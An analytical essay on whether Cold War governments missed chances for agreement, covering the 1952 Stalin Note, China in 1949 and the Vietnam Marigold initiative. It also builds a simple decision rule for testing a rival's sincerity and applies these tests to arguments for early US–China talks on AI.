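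Perhaps a better candidate for the missed chance came in December 1955, when Khrushchev said that Europe could have a security agreement while Germany remained divided. Soviet analysts believed that the British and especially the French might accept one. Roberts himself suggests that each German state could have stayed in its own bloc during a long transition. This would have resembled the arrangement that Jervis thought both sides could already tolerate, though they took two more decades to put it in writing. But in 1955 the Western governments wanted German unity as a condition of a security treaty, and Adenauer would have fought any bargain that accepted the GDR. If this was the missed chance, the West turned down an early détente based on dividing Germany, which is nearly the opposite of what Germans had regretted losing.

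### Whose consent would have counted?

Stalin's successors kept removing one another from power, which complicates the question of what "Moscow" would have accepted in 1953. Beria's colleagues arrested him 113 days after Stalin's death. Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955, and by that summer Molotov had lost control of foreign policy. The editors of the Cold War International History Project called this changing and insecure leadership a poor base for détente, and noted that each leader's fall became tied to a foreign policy dispute. Outsiders could easily misjudge who was in charge. After the Berlin conference, Dulles thought Molotov spoke with new personal authority, but 21 months later the Presidium overruled Molotov on his most important proposal.

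This makes the later talks weak evidence about 1953 and the effect of an earlier Western offer hard to predict. Larson treated the Soviet concessions of that spring as an attempt to lower tension through a series of conciliatory steps. Zubok replied that this kind of explanation underestimates the struggle for power, which drove some leaders to challenge Stalin's legacy and others to defend it. A warm American response might have helped the challengers by proving that concessions worked. Richter wondered whether Khrushchev and his allies, who were so anxious to look peaceful, could have resisted strong American pressure for a summit. But a warm response might also have ruined the challengers. Khrushchev accused Beria of serving foreign masters even though no Western government had supported Beria's plan, and the accusation would have been more convincing if Eisenhower had just endorsed it.

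An agreement would also have had to outlast the leaders who made it. Under the terms Moscow still offered in August 1953, foreign troops would leave Germany a year after a peace treaty. Even if the Berlin conference had succeeded and the four powers had quickly finished the treaty, by the end of 1954, the Soviet army would have been due to leave at about the time Khrushchev told the Presidium he wanted to preserve the East German system.

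## Has evidence from the other side ever settled such a claim?

Historians have no Soviet document that shows what Stalin would have done if the West had accepted his 1952 note. But in two other disputes, over China in 1949 and Vietnam in the 1960s, they obtained records or testimony from the other side. The Chinese evidence refuted the strongest version of the claim that a chance was missed. The Polish and Vietnamese evidence proved that a disputed offer of talks had been real, but did not show whether talks would have shortened the war.

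### An invitation to Beijing

When Communist troops captured Nanjing, the Nationalist capital, in April 1949, the American ambassador, John Leighton Stuart, stayed in the city. Stuart was a China-born missionary who had run Yenching University in Beijing for many years. The Communists put a former Yenching student, Huang Hua, in charge of foreign affairs in Nanjing, and he and Stuart began to meet in May. According to The Nanjinger's *On this Day in Chinese History; 6 June*, Huang had orders to see Stuart that day in a private capacity, and Stuart told him that the Americans' continued presence in Nanjing showed their attitude to the Nationalists.

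On 28 June Huang told Stuart that Mao and his chief diplomat, Zhou Enlai, would welcome him if he wanted to visit Beijing. Stuart asked Washington for permission, Acheson refused, and Stuart left China in August. Shaw wrote in *John Leighton Stuart and U.S.-Chinese Communist Rapprochement in 1949* that some scholars have claimed the trip could have prevented the later hostility between the two countries.

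Even at the time, the signals from the Communists were hard to interpret. On 1 July Mao published an article that put his party firmly on the Soviet side. The next day Stuart's aide, Philip Fugh, told Huang that the article contradicted a milder speech Mao had given in June. Huang said that the principles were about the same and that Mao "could not but talk in that vein", as Stuart reported in *The Ambassador in China (Stuart) to the Secretary of State*. Huang's reply could be taken as a hint that Mao didn't mean what he had written or as confirmation that he did.

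The wider argument went back to the Second World War. *Brushed Past*, a paper on American relations with the Chinese Communists, summarises it as the belief that the party's leaders were ideologically more flexible than Truman's officials realised, so Washington could have won them over if it had not seen everything in China through its rivalry with Moscow. The question mattered because American and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other in Korea by the end of 1950. But the historians who first made this argument had American records of what Communists had told Americans, and very few records of the Communists' internal discussions.

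### What Mao told his own party

That changed in the late 1980s. In *Not Yet a Revolution*, Chen (1998) described how, in 1989, he opened a box of books from China and found two volumes of Mao's papers that the party had printed for internal circulation. They included more than a hundred telegrams between Mao and foreign leaders such as Stalin. Other party collections covered the months when Huang was meeting Stuart.

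In March 1949 Mao told his Central Committee that it need not hurry to win recognition from Western governments, even for a fairly long time after victory. In May he approved Huang's meetings with Stuart to find out what the Americans wanted, and told Huang to listen more than he talked. Mao would consider diplomatic relations only if Washington broke with the Nationalists. When Huang passed on the message about Beijing, Mao's deputy, Liu Shaoqi, was already in Moscow, where Stalin promised the Chinese a loan of 300 million dollars.

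In 1997 the journal *Diplomatic History* published a symposium on the question. Chen's contribution called the lost chance a myth. He argued that Mao was hostile to the United States because a foreign enemy helped him keep the Chinese people mobilised for his revolution after the civil war. This is much like Jervis's explanation of why Stalin could not be reassured. The other contributors, John Garver, Michael Sheng and Odd Arne Westad, also found little or no chance that Washington could have kept Mao out of the Soviet camp. Warren Cohen, who introduced the essays, had taken the lost chance seriously in his earlier work but now retreated from that view.

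Mao's instructions are better evidence than the foreign ministry drafts historians have for the Stalin Note, because they came from the man who made the decisions. They also fit what his party did that summer. Chen's explanation of why Mao wanted an enemy is less certain, since it infers his motive from a pattern of behaviour.

The party also chose which papers to print, and at least one of them is misleading. The volumes Chen received include a telegram to Stalin, dated 2 October 1950, in which Mao said China would send troops to Korea. The Russian archives hold a different message of about the same date, in which he said it would not send them yet. The most likely explanation is that Mao drafted the first telegram but never sent it, which nobody could have discovered from the Chinese volumes alone.

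Britain's experience helps test the claim that American recognition of Mao's government would have led to normal relations. Britain recognised it in January 1950, but the two countries did not exchange ambassadors until 1972. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing objected to Britain's remaining dealings with the Nationalists on Taiwan, and the Korean War soon made relations harder. Still, Truman would have had to give up much more than the British did, and Mao was in no hurry to offer him anything in return.

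So the documents refute the claim that Washington could have turned Mao away from Stalin in 1949, and they make an early working relationship look very unlikely. They did not refute a narrower claim by the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who accepted that friendship was impossible but argued that recognition and direct contact might have helped the two countries avoid fighting in Korea. In October 1950 Zhou warned that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. He had to send the warning through the Indian ambassador, and officials in Washington, who distrusted the ambassador, discounted it.

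A later episode gives this claim some support. In the spring of 1965, China used British diplomats to tell Washington that it did not want war over Vietnam but would fight if the Americans bombed Chinese territory. President Lyndon Johnson limited the war accordingly, as the historian James Hershberg describes in *International Peace Initiatives* (2025). But China had already fought the Americans once by then, which made the threat easier to believe, so the better messenger may have made little difference. Chen also thought Mao was inclined to enter the Korean War before American troops got anywhere near the old border. So Christensen's version is still possible, but the Chinese papers have not proved it.

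### Old enemies with documents in front of them

Vietnam had been divided since 1954, and by the mid-1960s the United States was fighting to preserve the anti-communist government in Saigon against southern guerrillas and the communist North, governed from Hanoi. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the escalation, became convinced thirty years later that both sides had missed concrete chances to end the fighting, and that each "could have achieved our geopolitical objectives without that terrible loss of life" (The New York Times Magazine, 1997).

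To test this, he used a method that James Blight, a professor at Brown University, called critical oral history. It combines participants' memories, scholars' knowledge of the subject, and documents from the time, according to The Dartmouth's *McNamara sees foreign policy errors* (2000). The organisers first gather whatever papers the two governments have released. Former officials then tell their old opponents what they wanted and feared, while historians point out where a document contradicts them. Blight said that Americans had spent thirty years talking to themselves about the war, and that the Vietnamese had done the same.

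McNamara had taken part in similar meetings on the Cuban missile crisis. At a 1992 meeting in Havana, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov said that Soviet forces in Cuba had had short-range nuclear weapons, which American planners had not known. He also said that the local commander could have used them without asking Moscow. Soviet documents later confirmed that the weapons were there, in larger numbers than he had mentioned, but corrected his account by showing that Moscow had reserved the decision to use them when the crisis began. Gribkov's testimony had still led historians to an important fact that they might not have looked for.

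In November 1995 McNamara went to Vietnam to propose a conference, and he also hoped to persuade the government to open its archives (Associated Press, *McNamara in Vietnam*, Los Angeles Times, 1995). The conference took place in Hanoi from 20 to 23 June 1997. Brown University's *Former U.S., Vietnamese leaders to reexamine war, chances for peace* (1997) announced delegations of thirteen, led by McNamara and Nguyen Co Thach, a former Vietnamese foreign minister. They were to decide whether, between 1961 and 1968, either side had missed a chance to avoid or end the war and, if so, why. Both sides nearly walked out of the project several times.

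According to Publishers Weekly, the resulting book, *Argument Without End* (1999), blamed the escalation on mistaken mindsets, mutual ignorance and misunderstanding. This is very close to Larson's theory of mistrust. One example was an attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965, while Johnson's national security adviser was visiting Saigon. Washington saw it as a deliberate provocation by Hanoi and began bombing the North. A Vietnamese general later told the Americans that a local commander had ordered the attack without knowing about the visit.

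If the general was right, Johnson's advisers saw a message where there was none. But the Vietnamese had opened very few of their files, so the Americans had little to check his account against. The method is supposed to check participants' memories against documents, and in Hanoi historians could do this properly only for the American side. They could confront McNamara with his own memoranda from 1965, but they had no comparable papers to show Thach.

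The participants also had reasons to remember selectively. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times (1999) suspected that McNamara wanted to ease his conscience by showing that both sides were responsible. The reviewer also reported that the Council on Foreign Relations had declined to take part because it did not want to rescue his reputation. The Vietnamese officials lived under the party that had won the war, and they were more willing to discuss American mistakes than their own. All the participants knew how the war had ended, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that they could not easily set that knowledge aside.

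The Kirkus review of *Argument Without End* complained about the rigid procedures, which focused the meetings on "mindsets" and "missed opportunities". The reviewer mostly attacked McNamara's character, but this complaint is fair. People who spend four days looking for missed opportunities are likely to find some, and former officials may prefer to believe that they misunderstood the enemy rather than that they knew what it wanted and fought anyway. The conference could show that each government had misread the other, but showing that they had missed a settlement would have required evidence that Hanoi in the 1960s would have accepted terms that Washington could also accept.

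### The Polish channel

Hershberg instead pursued a single case and found documents. Between 1965 and 1968, governments and individuals made hundreds of attempts to start talks between Washington and Hanoi. North Vietnam refused to talk until the Americans stopped bombing it, and the Americans refused to stop until they knew what they would get in return.

In 1966 a Polish diplomat, Janusz Lewandowski, tried to find a way around this. Poland belonged to the commission that had supervised the 1954 ceasefire, so he lived in Saigon but could travel to Hanoi, where communist leaders received him as a comrade. In mid-November he met the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, at the Italian ambassador's home. Lodge told him that the United States would now agree to leave within six months of peace and accept a neutral South Vietnam. It would also stop the bombing first, in a halt that would look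 unconditional, as long as both sides had secretly agreed on what each would do afterwards.

Lewandowski took these terms to Hanoi. On 1 December he returned with a ten-point summary and told Lodge that Washington could confirm the points directly with the North Vietnamese ambassador in Warsaw. Lodge was delighted, though he had small reservations about two of them. Despite Polish warnings, American aircraft bombed the Hanoi area on 2, 4, 13 and 14 December, the first raids there in five months. The initiative, which American officials had code-named Marigold, collapsed.

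Johnson later called Marigold a "dry creek" and insisted that the North Vietnamese had never been ready to talk. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, called it a sham. The factual question was whether Hanoi had authorised the Poles to arrange a meeting, and for decades people could only argue about what was plausible. According to the Pentagon's secret history, Hanoi probably had, because the Poles would have risked too much by inventing the authorisation. British officials, who had heard both the American and the Polish accounts, concluded that the Poles probably lacked a clear mandate. The historian George Herring wrote in 1983 that North Vietnam might equally have been using the Poles to see what it could get.

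Hershberg (2012), in *Cracking a Vietnam War Mystery*, published the cables Lewandowski had sent to Warsaw. On 25 November 1966, the North Vietnamese prime minister, Pham Van Dong, asked him to tell Lodge that the Americans could confirm their views through the ambassador in Warsaw. Lewandowski was to present this as his own message, without naming Dong. When they met again on 28 November, Dong promised a positive attitude if the American position proved promising. Lewandowski thought the leadership had made the decision collectively, with some argument.

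The two cables differ on the bombing. In the first, Dong said a halt was the minimum required before any kind of talks. In the second, he said it was not a necessary condition for a meeting in Warsaw. Lewandowski's comments help to reconcile them, since he expected Hanoi to wait until the Americans had confirmed their terms before demanding a halt. Dong had therefore agreed to a first meeting while the bombing continued, but probably not to a negotiation.

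Lewandowski longed for peace and might have exaggerated what he heard, so Hershberg needed other evidence. Vietnamese authors with access to internal records had independently described Dong's offer. Hanoi had also sent a courier to Warsaw with instructions for its ambassador, which would have been pointless if it had not agreed to a meeting. Johnson's officials were wrong about the mandate. Lewandowski's cables are also more useful than Hershberg's roughly fifty hours of interviews with him, because he wrote them before he knew that the effort would fail. Forty years later, he still believed that the war could have ended in 1966 or soon after.

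The courier's later testimony illustrates the limits of oral history. In 1999 he told Hershberg that the North Vietnamese ambassador had waited for his American counterpart, John Gronouski, on 6 December 1966, and that Gronouski never came. *Who Murdered "Marigold"?*, the introduction to Hershberg's book, opens with that scene. But American records contain no sign that anyone had arranged a meeting for that day, which Gronouski spent negotiating with the Polish foreign minister. The courier may have accurately remembered what his embassy expected without knowing that the Americans had made no appointment.

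### Would talks in Warsaw have led anywhere?

In his book, Hershberg calls Marigold a missed opportunity and argues that its failure turned Hanoi against negotiation and towards the Tet Offensive, the major North Vietnamese attack of early 1968. He is more guarded in his 2025 chapter, where he considers the question of authorisation settled but reports that historians still disagree about how much it matters. Several of those who know the Vietnamese sources best remain sceptical, because leaders in both capitals still wanted a military victory. The most important records, including those of the Politburo in Hanoi, are still closed.

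The evidence about Hanoi's preferences gives little support to the claim that a chance was missed. At the start of 1966 another Polish envoy had urged the North Vietnamese leaders to negotiate. They had just decided to press for military victory, and President Ho Chi Minh told him that the Americans simply had to get out. In a document that American forces later captured, party leader Le Duan told southern fighters that Hanoi supported negotiations to prove its concern for peace, and that the fighters should not depend on the talks.

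Hershberg suggests that both sides might have accepted a bargain in which the Americans left with their dignity intact and Hanoi waited some years before uniting the country. Dong told Lewandowski that his side was patient and did not want to humiliate the United States. But the ten points also stated that Washington would never accept unification under military pressure, and the Saigon government had taken no part in drafting them. Johnson might have signed such an agreement if he believed South Vietnam would survive, and Hanoi might have done so if it expected South Vietnam to fall. Such an agreement would meet Larson's definition, but one side would have been wrong, and the agreement might not have lasted once it became clear which.

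Jervis admired the book but said it was impossible to answer what would have happened if the envoys had met. He noticed that the North Vietnamese instructions made some decisions depend on whether the Americans were "polite and not arrogant". Even with the complete Politburo records, historians might not be able to work out how the meeting would have gone, because Hanoi had not made those decisions in advance.

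### A preference, a decision and a meeting

In the Chinese case, the decisive evidence came from Mao's papers, which showed that he was not looking for what the Americans might have offered. The larger claim depended in part on his wanting it.

In the case of Marigold, a recorded decision settled the yes-or-no question of whether Hanoi had agreed in November 1966 to a meeting. A similar record settled an earlier dispute. In 1964 the United Nations secretary-general, U Thant, said privately that North Vietnam was willing to meet American officials, and Rusk later accused him of lying. Decades later, a Norwegian scholar found a Soviet diplomatic report from Hanoi confirming that the North Vietnamese had agreed that August. Hershberg still doubts that the meeting would have accomplished much.

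Contact between two sides is weak evidence that they could have reached a settlement. Huang and Stuart met several times while Mao was moving closer to Moscow. In the summer of 1965, a retired American official and a North Vietnamese diplomat held four serious conversations in Paris, but the Vietnamese diplomat did not appear for the fifth, and nobody has established why.

Washington and Hanoi began regular talks in Paris in May 1968 and signed an agreement in January 1973, four years and eight months later. If talks in Warsaw had begun in December 1966 and taken as long, they would have ended in August 1971. About 6,250 Americans had died in the war when Lewandowski brought his ten points to Lodge, and most of the more than 58,000 who eventually died had been killed by the summer of 1971. Earlier talks might have gone faster or slower because neither side had yet suffered the losses of 1968.

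## If the rival's answer cannot be known, was it still a mistake not to ask?

Nobody knows whether talks in Warsaw would have shortened the Vietnam War, but Johnson could have made a sensible decision in December 1966 without knowing. American aircraft had not attacked the Hanoi area for five months. Holding off for a few more weeks, while the Poles tried to arrange a meeting, would probably have done little harm, and a settlement would have been worth a great deal. A critic can therefore blame Johnson for the raids without proving that Hanoi would have made peace. The critic only has to show that, given what Johnson's government knew then, finding out was worth the delay.

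### When is it worth asking?

Asking is worthwhile when the chance that the rival's offer is real, multiplied by the value of a settlement, exceeds the cost of asking. With p for the chance, V for the value and C for the cost, the rule is:

p × V > C

Suppose a government values a settlement at 100 points and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival's offer is real. The expected gain from asking is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, so the government should ask if asking would do 5 points of harm, but not if it would do 15. Two officials can agree that an offer is almost certainly a bluff and still disagree about testing it, because they disagree about how much harm asking would do. Strictly, the probability should be the chance that asking leads to a settlement, since talks with a sincere rival can also fail.

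In September 1945 Patterson made nearly this argument to Truman. Experts had advised Stimson that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help in four to twenty years, and that a war fought with the weapons an arms race would produce might end civilisation. Patterson therefore saw enormous value in an agreement, while the United States would risk only an atomic lead that it would lose anyway.

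The difficulty with his argument is that following the rule means making even a nearly hopeless approach if V is large enough. An opponent could also argue that a naive approach itself risked the end of civilisation, because it would help Stalin get the bomb sooner. Stimson at least weighed the two risks, and he feared Soviet distrust more than a somewhat earlier Soviet bomb.

### What did officials think asking would cost?

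On 11 April 1952, two days after the second Soviet note on Germany, a few American officials discussed how to test whether Moscow would allow free elections. *Aufzeichnung von Louis H. Pollak über eine Besprechung* (Pollak, 1952) records their conversation. Two of them, Tufts and Scammon, saw little use in investigating conditions in East Germany, because all that mattered was whether the Soviets were willing. They proposed opening the borders on an agreed date and letting every party campaign throughout Germany, with public meetings and loudspeaker vans. They would watch what happened to the Social Democrats most closely, since that party would compete with the communists for East German workers. They expected to know within days, or perhaps hours, whether Moscow was serious.

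Paul Nitze, the head of the State Department's planning staff, and his colleague Ferguson argued that either answer from Moscow would help. If Moscow was willing to leave East Germany, it could block West Germany's integration into the West whenever it liked, and Washington needed to know that before planning its European policy. If Moscow refused, West Germans would see that the offer was false, and integration would go faster.

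Their argument extends the rule, because a refusal can also be valuable. If exposing a bluff is worth 10 points in the example above, the expected benefit of asking is (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 10), or 19 points, so even a test with a downside of 15 points is worthwhile.

A third official, Jessup, wondered whether it would be better to wait until the Western governments had signed the General Treaty and the treaty for a European army, and perhaps until parliaments had ratified them. He said many of his colleagues opposed anything that would distract West Germans from the signing. Acheson took much the same position the next day in a State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1952). His main aim was to avoid slowing the treaties, so he wanted the Western reply to show no willingness to attend a general four-power meeting. He also worried that a long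 delay in answering would look like indecision or a split among the allies.

But if the West had waited until after ratification, it could have learned only whether Moscow would still give up East Germany when it had less to gain. Ferguson also thought that failing to make the offer would itself delay the treaties, and that the Soviet Union would still be able to halt integration until someone tested its intentions.

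Similar arguments arose after Stalin's death over C. D. Jackson's plan for a meeting of foreign ministers. *Memorandum by the Administrative Assistant to the President (Hughes) to the President*, dated 10 March 1953, summarised both sides. Jackson's supporters thought that a Soviet refusal would be a huge propaganda victory, and that acceptance would bring the new leaders into talks while they were still disoriented. The State Department replied that Washington would have to consult Britain and France first, and that announcing a meeting would slow work on the European army. It also expected divisions in Moscow to take weeks or months to appear, because fear was holding the leaders together for the moment.

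Dulles described the risks more dramatically the next day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 136th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). He said that if Washington called a meeting without its allies' consent to the agenda, they would think American leadership erratic. Discussing German unity there would "ruin every prospect" of ratifying the army treaty and would amount to inviting the fall of the French, German and Italian governments. He expected the Soviets to stall and Europeans who wanted to stay neutral to take heart. Jackson answered that Europeans were cool towards the army because they doubted America's commitment to it, and that a strong American effort would reassure them. Eisenhower said that American diplomats had already applied such pressure, and that the European governments were afraid of their own peoples.

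Dulles had good reason to worry about the allies, but he overstated the harm that asking would do. He told the same meeting that, whatever Washington did, he could not guarantee the army would come into being. The harm from asking was therefore only the amount by which talks would reduce the army's chances. If the army was worth 60 points, and talks would have cut its chance of ratification from 50 per cent to 30, the expected loss would have been 60 × 0.2, or 12 points, rather than 60. Historians can fairly hold his own doubts in March 1953 against him, but not the army's later failure, which he could not yet have known about.

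Nobody in the minutes estimated how likely Moscow was to make an acceptable agreement on Germany. Jackson wanted to seize the initiative, and Dulles assumed that a meeting would achieve nothing. But Dulles did suggest a smaller test, in which Eisenhower could call for an end to the fighting in Korea and Indochina and, if the Soviets cooperated, the two sides could go on to other matters. This resembles the series of small agreements that Larson recommended. The Korean armistice and then the Berlin conference followed, so Dulles's defenders can argue that he did ask, in stages, though Moscow's position on East Germany had hardened by the second stage.

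### What separates a sincere rival from a bluffer?

A test is useful only if a sincere rival is more likely to pass it than a bluffer. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* traces the idea of a costly signal to a distinction Jervis drew in 1970 between signals that are easy to send and what he called indices. An index could also be behaviour too much a part of a government's character to fake.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that their public will punish them for breaking. The second method was less useful to Stalin, who had no voters to fear. A Western government that wanted proof of his sincerity therefore had more reason to ask for an immediate concession.

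But a state can ask for too much. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the game behind his theory. Two states meet twice, and each time both choose whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. A benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a partner that cooperates.

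| What happens | Benign state's payoff | Hostile state's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

The first meeting matters less than the second, so its payoffs are a fraction, s, of those in the table. Suppose each state thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the other is benign. Suppose also that benign states cooperate at the first meeting and hostile ones don't.

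A hostile state that follows this pattern can expect 0.2 × 2 × s, or 0.4s, from the first meeting. It gets nothing from the second, because it has revealed that it is hostile. If it pretends to be benign, it can expect to lose 0.6s in the first meeting (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6) and gain 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, in the second by exploiting a partner it has fooled. Pretending is therefore the better choice only if s is below 0.4.

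A benign state that cooperates can expect to lose 0.4s at the first meeting (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4) and gain 0.4 at the second. If it refuses to cooperate, it can expect to gain 0.2s at the first meeting and nothing at the second. It will therefore cooperate as long as s is below about 0.67.

If the first meeting is worth between 0.4 and 0.67 times as much as the second, only a benign state cooperates, so cooperating proves that its intentions are benign. When trust is lower, the first step has to be smaller, but a suitable step always exists. Realists had argued that such signals would usually involve too little risk to be believed or be too dangerous to send.

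When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, benign players did recognise each other best at intermediate stakes, but the effect was much smaller than the theory predicts. Even the best signals left players with considerable doubt. Kydd thought well-chosen stakes could overcome low initial trust, but in the experiment low trust still made cooperation harder. One good test therefore probably would not have revealed Stalin's intentions.

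The plan for free campaigning would have been hard for a bluffer to accept, because the Social Democrats might have won over the workers whom the East German communists claimed to represent. It may also have been above Kydd's upper limit, because even a Soviet government willing to trade East Germany for neutrality would have hesitated to open the border before it knew what it would get in return.

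### How much would an answer have shown?

Suppose that before the test, Western officials saw a 20% chance that Moscow was sincere. A sincere government would have a 70% chance of accepting the test, and a bluffer 10%. The chance that Moscow is sincere and accepts is then 14% (0.2 × 0.7), and the chance that it is bluffing and accepts is 8% (0.8 × 0.1). The matching figures for refusal are 6% and 72%. If Moscow accepts, officials would raise their estimate that it is sincere to about 64% (0.14 ÷ 0.22). If it refuses, they would lower it to about 8% (0.06 ÷ 0.78).

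Two badly chosen tests would have changed the same officials' minds much less.

| Test | Sincere rival accepts | Bluffer accepts | Estimate after acceptance | Estimate after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Too cheap | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Terms too harsh | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Suppose full negotiations would take away 30 points and a settlement with a sincere rival would add 100. Negotiating is then worthwhile only if the chance of sincerity is above 0.3, so officials who start at 0.2 would not negotiate. With the well-chosen test, they would negotiate if Moscow accepted. The average gain is (0.14 × 100) − (0.22 × 30), or 7.4 points, so the test is worth running if it takes away 5 points but not if it takes away 15. The test that is easy to accept is worth nothing, because even acceptance leaves the estimate at 0.22, too low to justify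 negotiating. The harsh test is worth less than a point, because the rival would rarely accept it.

The West did test Moscow's sincerity in 1952, through the United Nations commission on free elections, which East Germany refused to admit. The Spectator (1952) reported on 16 May that Moscow had proposed an inquiry by the four occupying powers instead. A bluffer would have refused the commission, but so might a sincere government, because the General Assembly had set it up over Soviet objections.

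The Western governments also kept demanding elections first. The American government repeated this demand in its note of 13 May, published by the State Department, and on 10 July proposed a four-power meeting about the commission's work. In September Acheson (1952) drafted a note renewing the proposal and expressing regret at the Soviet refusal. If Sethe was right that these terms required Moscow to give up too much in advance, Moscow's refusal is only weak evidence of bad faith.

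Some people wanted to set the Soviets a test they would fail. According to a footnote to a telegram by Acheson (1952), Euler, a leader of the West German Free Democrats, considered the Soviet offer insincere and thought insisting on free elections was the best way to show this. A demand chosen to bring a refusal may make good propaganda, but the refusal is weak evidence of the rival's intentions if a sincere government would probably have refused too.

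Low-cost tests can also be useful sometimes. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2024) argued that even a threat with no direct cost can carry information, because it may damage the whole relationship between two states, which a less determined state has reason to avoid. His argument is harder to apply to friendly offers, which don't carry the same danger. In experiments for *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that most kinds of costly signal became more credible when the cost was high, but that one kind, whose costs the sender can later reduce, helped even when the cost was low.

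The calculation also assumes that the rival's aims are already settled, but talks might change them. Stimson thought working with the Soviet Union on the bomb would speed up its slow movement towards individual liberty. Dulles warned in 1953 that a hasty approach might instead strengthen loyalty within what he called the Soviet "family". Either effect is possible, so a critic who assumes talks would have softened the rival has to explain why they would not have hardened it.

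Testing Stalin's note could have been worthwhile even if it was a bluff, because he might have been forced to keep his offer. He had made it publicly to win over the German public, and backing out after the West accepted would have embarrassed him in front of them. If he had let West German parties campaign in the east even for a few weeks, he might have found it hard to stop them without another Berlin crisis. But a government forced into an agreement has a strong reason to cheat later, so the West would have needed terms that were hard to reverse.

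### Who has to prove what?

A historian explaining why the Cold War lasted should not assume either that an agreement was possible or that it wasn't. Both are claims about what would have happened, and whoever makes one has to support it. If the Soviet files contain no evidence either way, the historian can leave the question open.

A critic who blames a government for not asking has to show that officials had a practical way to test the rival's intentions and good reason to think it worth trying despite the drawbacks. The critic doesn't have to show how the rival would have answered, but can't use Soviet documents that opened later as evidence.

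A fair rule would make the burden of proof depend on what a government would have had to risk or give up by asking. If that was little and the answer would have been informative, officials owe an explanation for not asking. If it was a lot, the critic has to show that the chance of success was high enough to justify it. Presuming that officials were right, as criminal courts presume innocence, would protect them too much. Wrongly blaming a dead statesman does less harm than punishing an innocent person, and the people of East Germany would have suffered most from a wrong decision. Presuming that every unasked question was a mistake would be just as unreasonable, because governments can always think of more questions than they have time to ask.

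By this rule, the case against the West is strongest for the spring of 1952. Acheson thought that a limited meeting on elections would not make the West Germans much less willing to finish the treaties. He saw the meeting as a way to expose a sham, and later that spring he was ready to go further. But the Western governments did not propose even the limited meeting until July, more than a month after they had signed the treaties. Adenauer's opposition helps to explain the delay, but the question was still worth asking. Steininger's verdict that the West threw away the chance to find out is therefore fair for the weeks before the signing, even if Stalin was bluffing.

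Dulles has a better defence for March 1953, because he had specific reasons to fear for allied governments and suggested starting with the war in Korea. His defence became weaker in May, when Churchill publicly asked for a summit, because refusing talks then also meant disagreeing with an ally. The danger to Adenauer and the French government remained, however.

The answer for 1945 depends on what Truman would have asked. Offering to stop making bombs without requiring inspection would have risked a lot, so his critics would need much better evidence that Stalin might have kept his side of the bargain. A frank private conversation of the kind Holloway suggested would have risked little, so Truman's defenders need to explain why he didn't try it.

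## What do the historians' tests imply for arguments about earlier AI talks with a rival?

Truman could have spoken frankly to Stalin in 1945 at little risk, and people now cite that year when they argue about the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Many people want the two governments to agree on limits before the technology becomes too dangerous to control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

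Writers who want talks make three different claims, sometimes in the same article.

| Claim | What its defender has to show |
|---|---|
| 1945 shows that an early approach to a rival would have worked. | Stalin would have accepted an agreement and kept it, and the reasons also apply to AI |
| Washington and Beijing should already have begun serious talks on AI. | Beijing would have accepted particular terms at a particular date, or at least asking would have cost little and Washington didn't ask |
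| A chance exists now and will close. | An agreement is likelier now than it will be later, for a stated reason, or at least asking now is worth what it costs |

The best-known warning that a chance for agreement on AI will pass is Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Henry Kissinger had negotiated nuclear arms limits with Moscow in the 1970s, and Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard. They wrote that only the United States and China could train the most advanced AI systems, which gave the two countries "a narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss AI in person around a summit that November.

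### How much does 1945 prove?

Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* merges several of the first atomic proposals into one. In their account, Stimson suggests sharing the American monopoly with Stalin and Churchill, Truman appoints a committee under Acheson to pursue the idea, and Baruch takes the result to the United Nations, where Gromyko rejects it. But Stimson had proposed a halt to bomb-making and a direct approach to Moscow, and Attlee had already replaced Churchill. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes rather than Truman authorised Acheson's committee, in January 1946. The committee's plan for an international authority then went to the kind of large forum that Stimson had warned against. Someone who knew only this essay would think Moscow had rejected Stimson's proposal, but nobody had put it to Stalin.

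These mistakes barely weaken the essay's argument, because Kissinger and Allison took most of their lessons from later arms treaties and never claimed that an earlier approach would have worked. Other writers do imply this. A June 2026 blog post, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (also published on LessWrong as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*), describes the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, as "effectively closing the window for a central atomic authority". That implies the window was open before 1949, which is an agreement claim about Stalin. The post is otherwise cautious. Its author isn't sure which lessons matter most, and observes that the best people can negotiate in the best faith and still achieve nothing.

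Zaidi and Dafoe called the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They thought clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. The result might have changed if the Soviet Union had been content to be the junior power, if the two sides had had fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, or if their military strength had been equal. These are very large changes under the minimal-rewrite rule. They also mention a small change from Zubok, who speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. But no diplomat could have arranged that, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to open talks.

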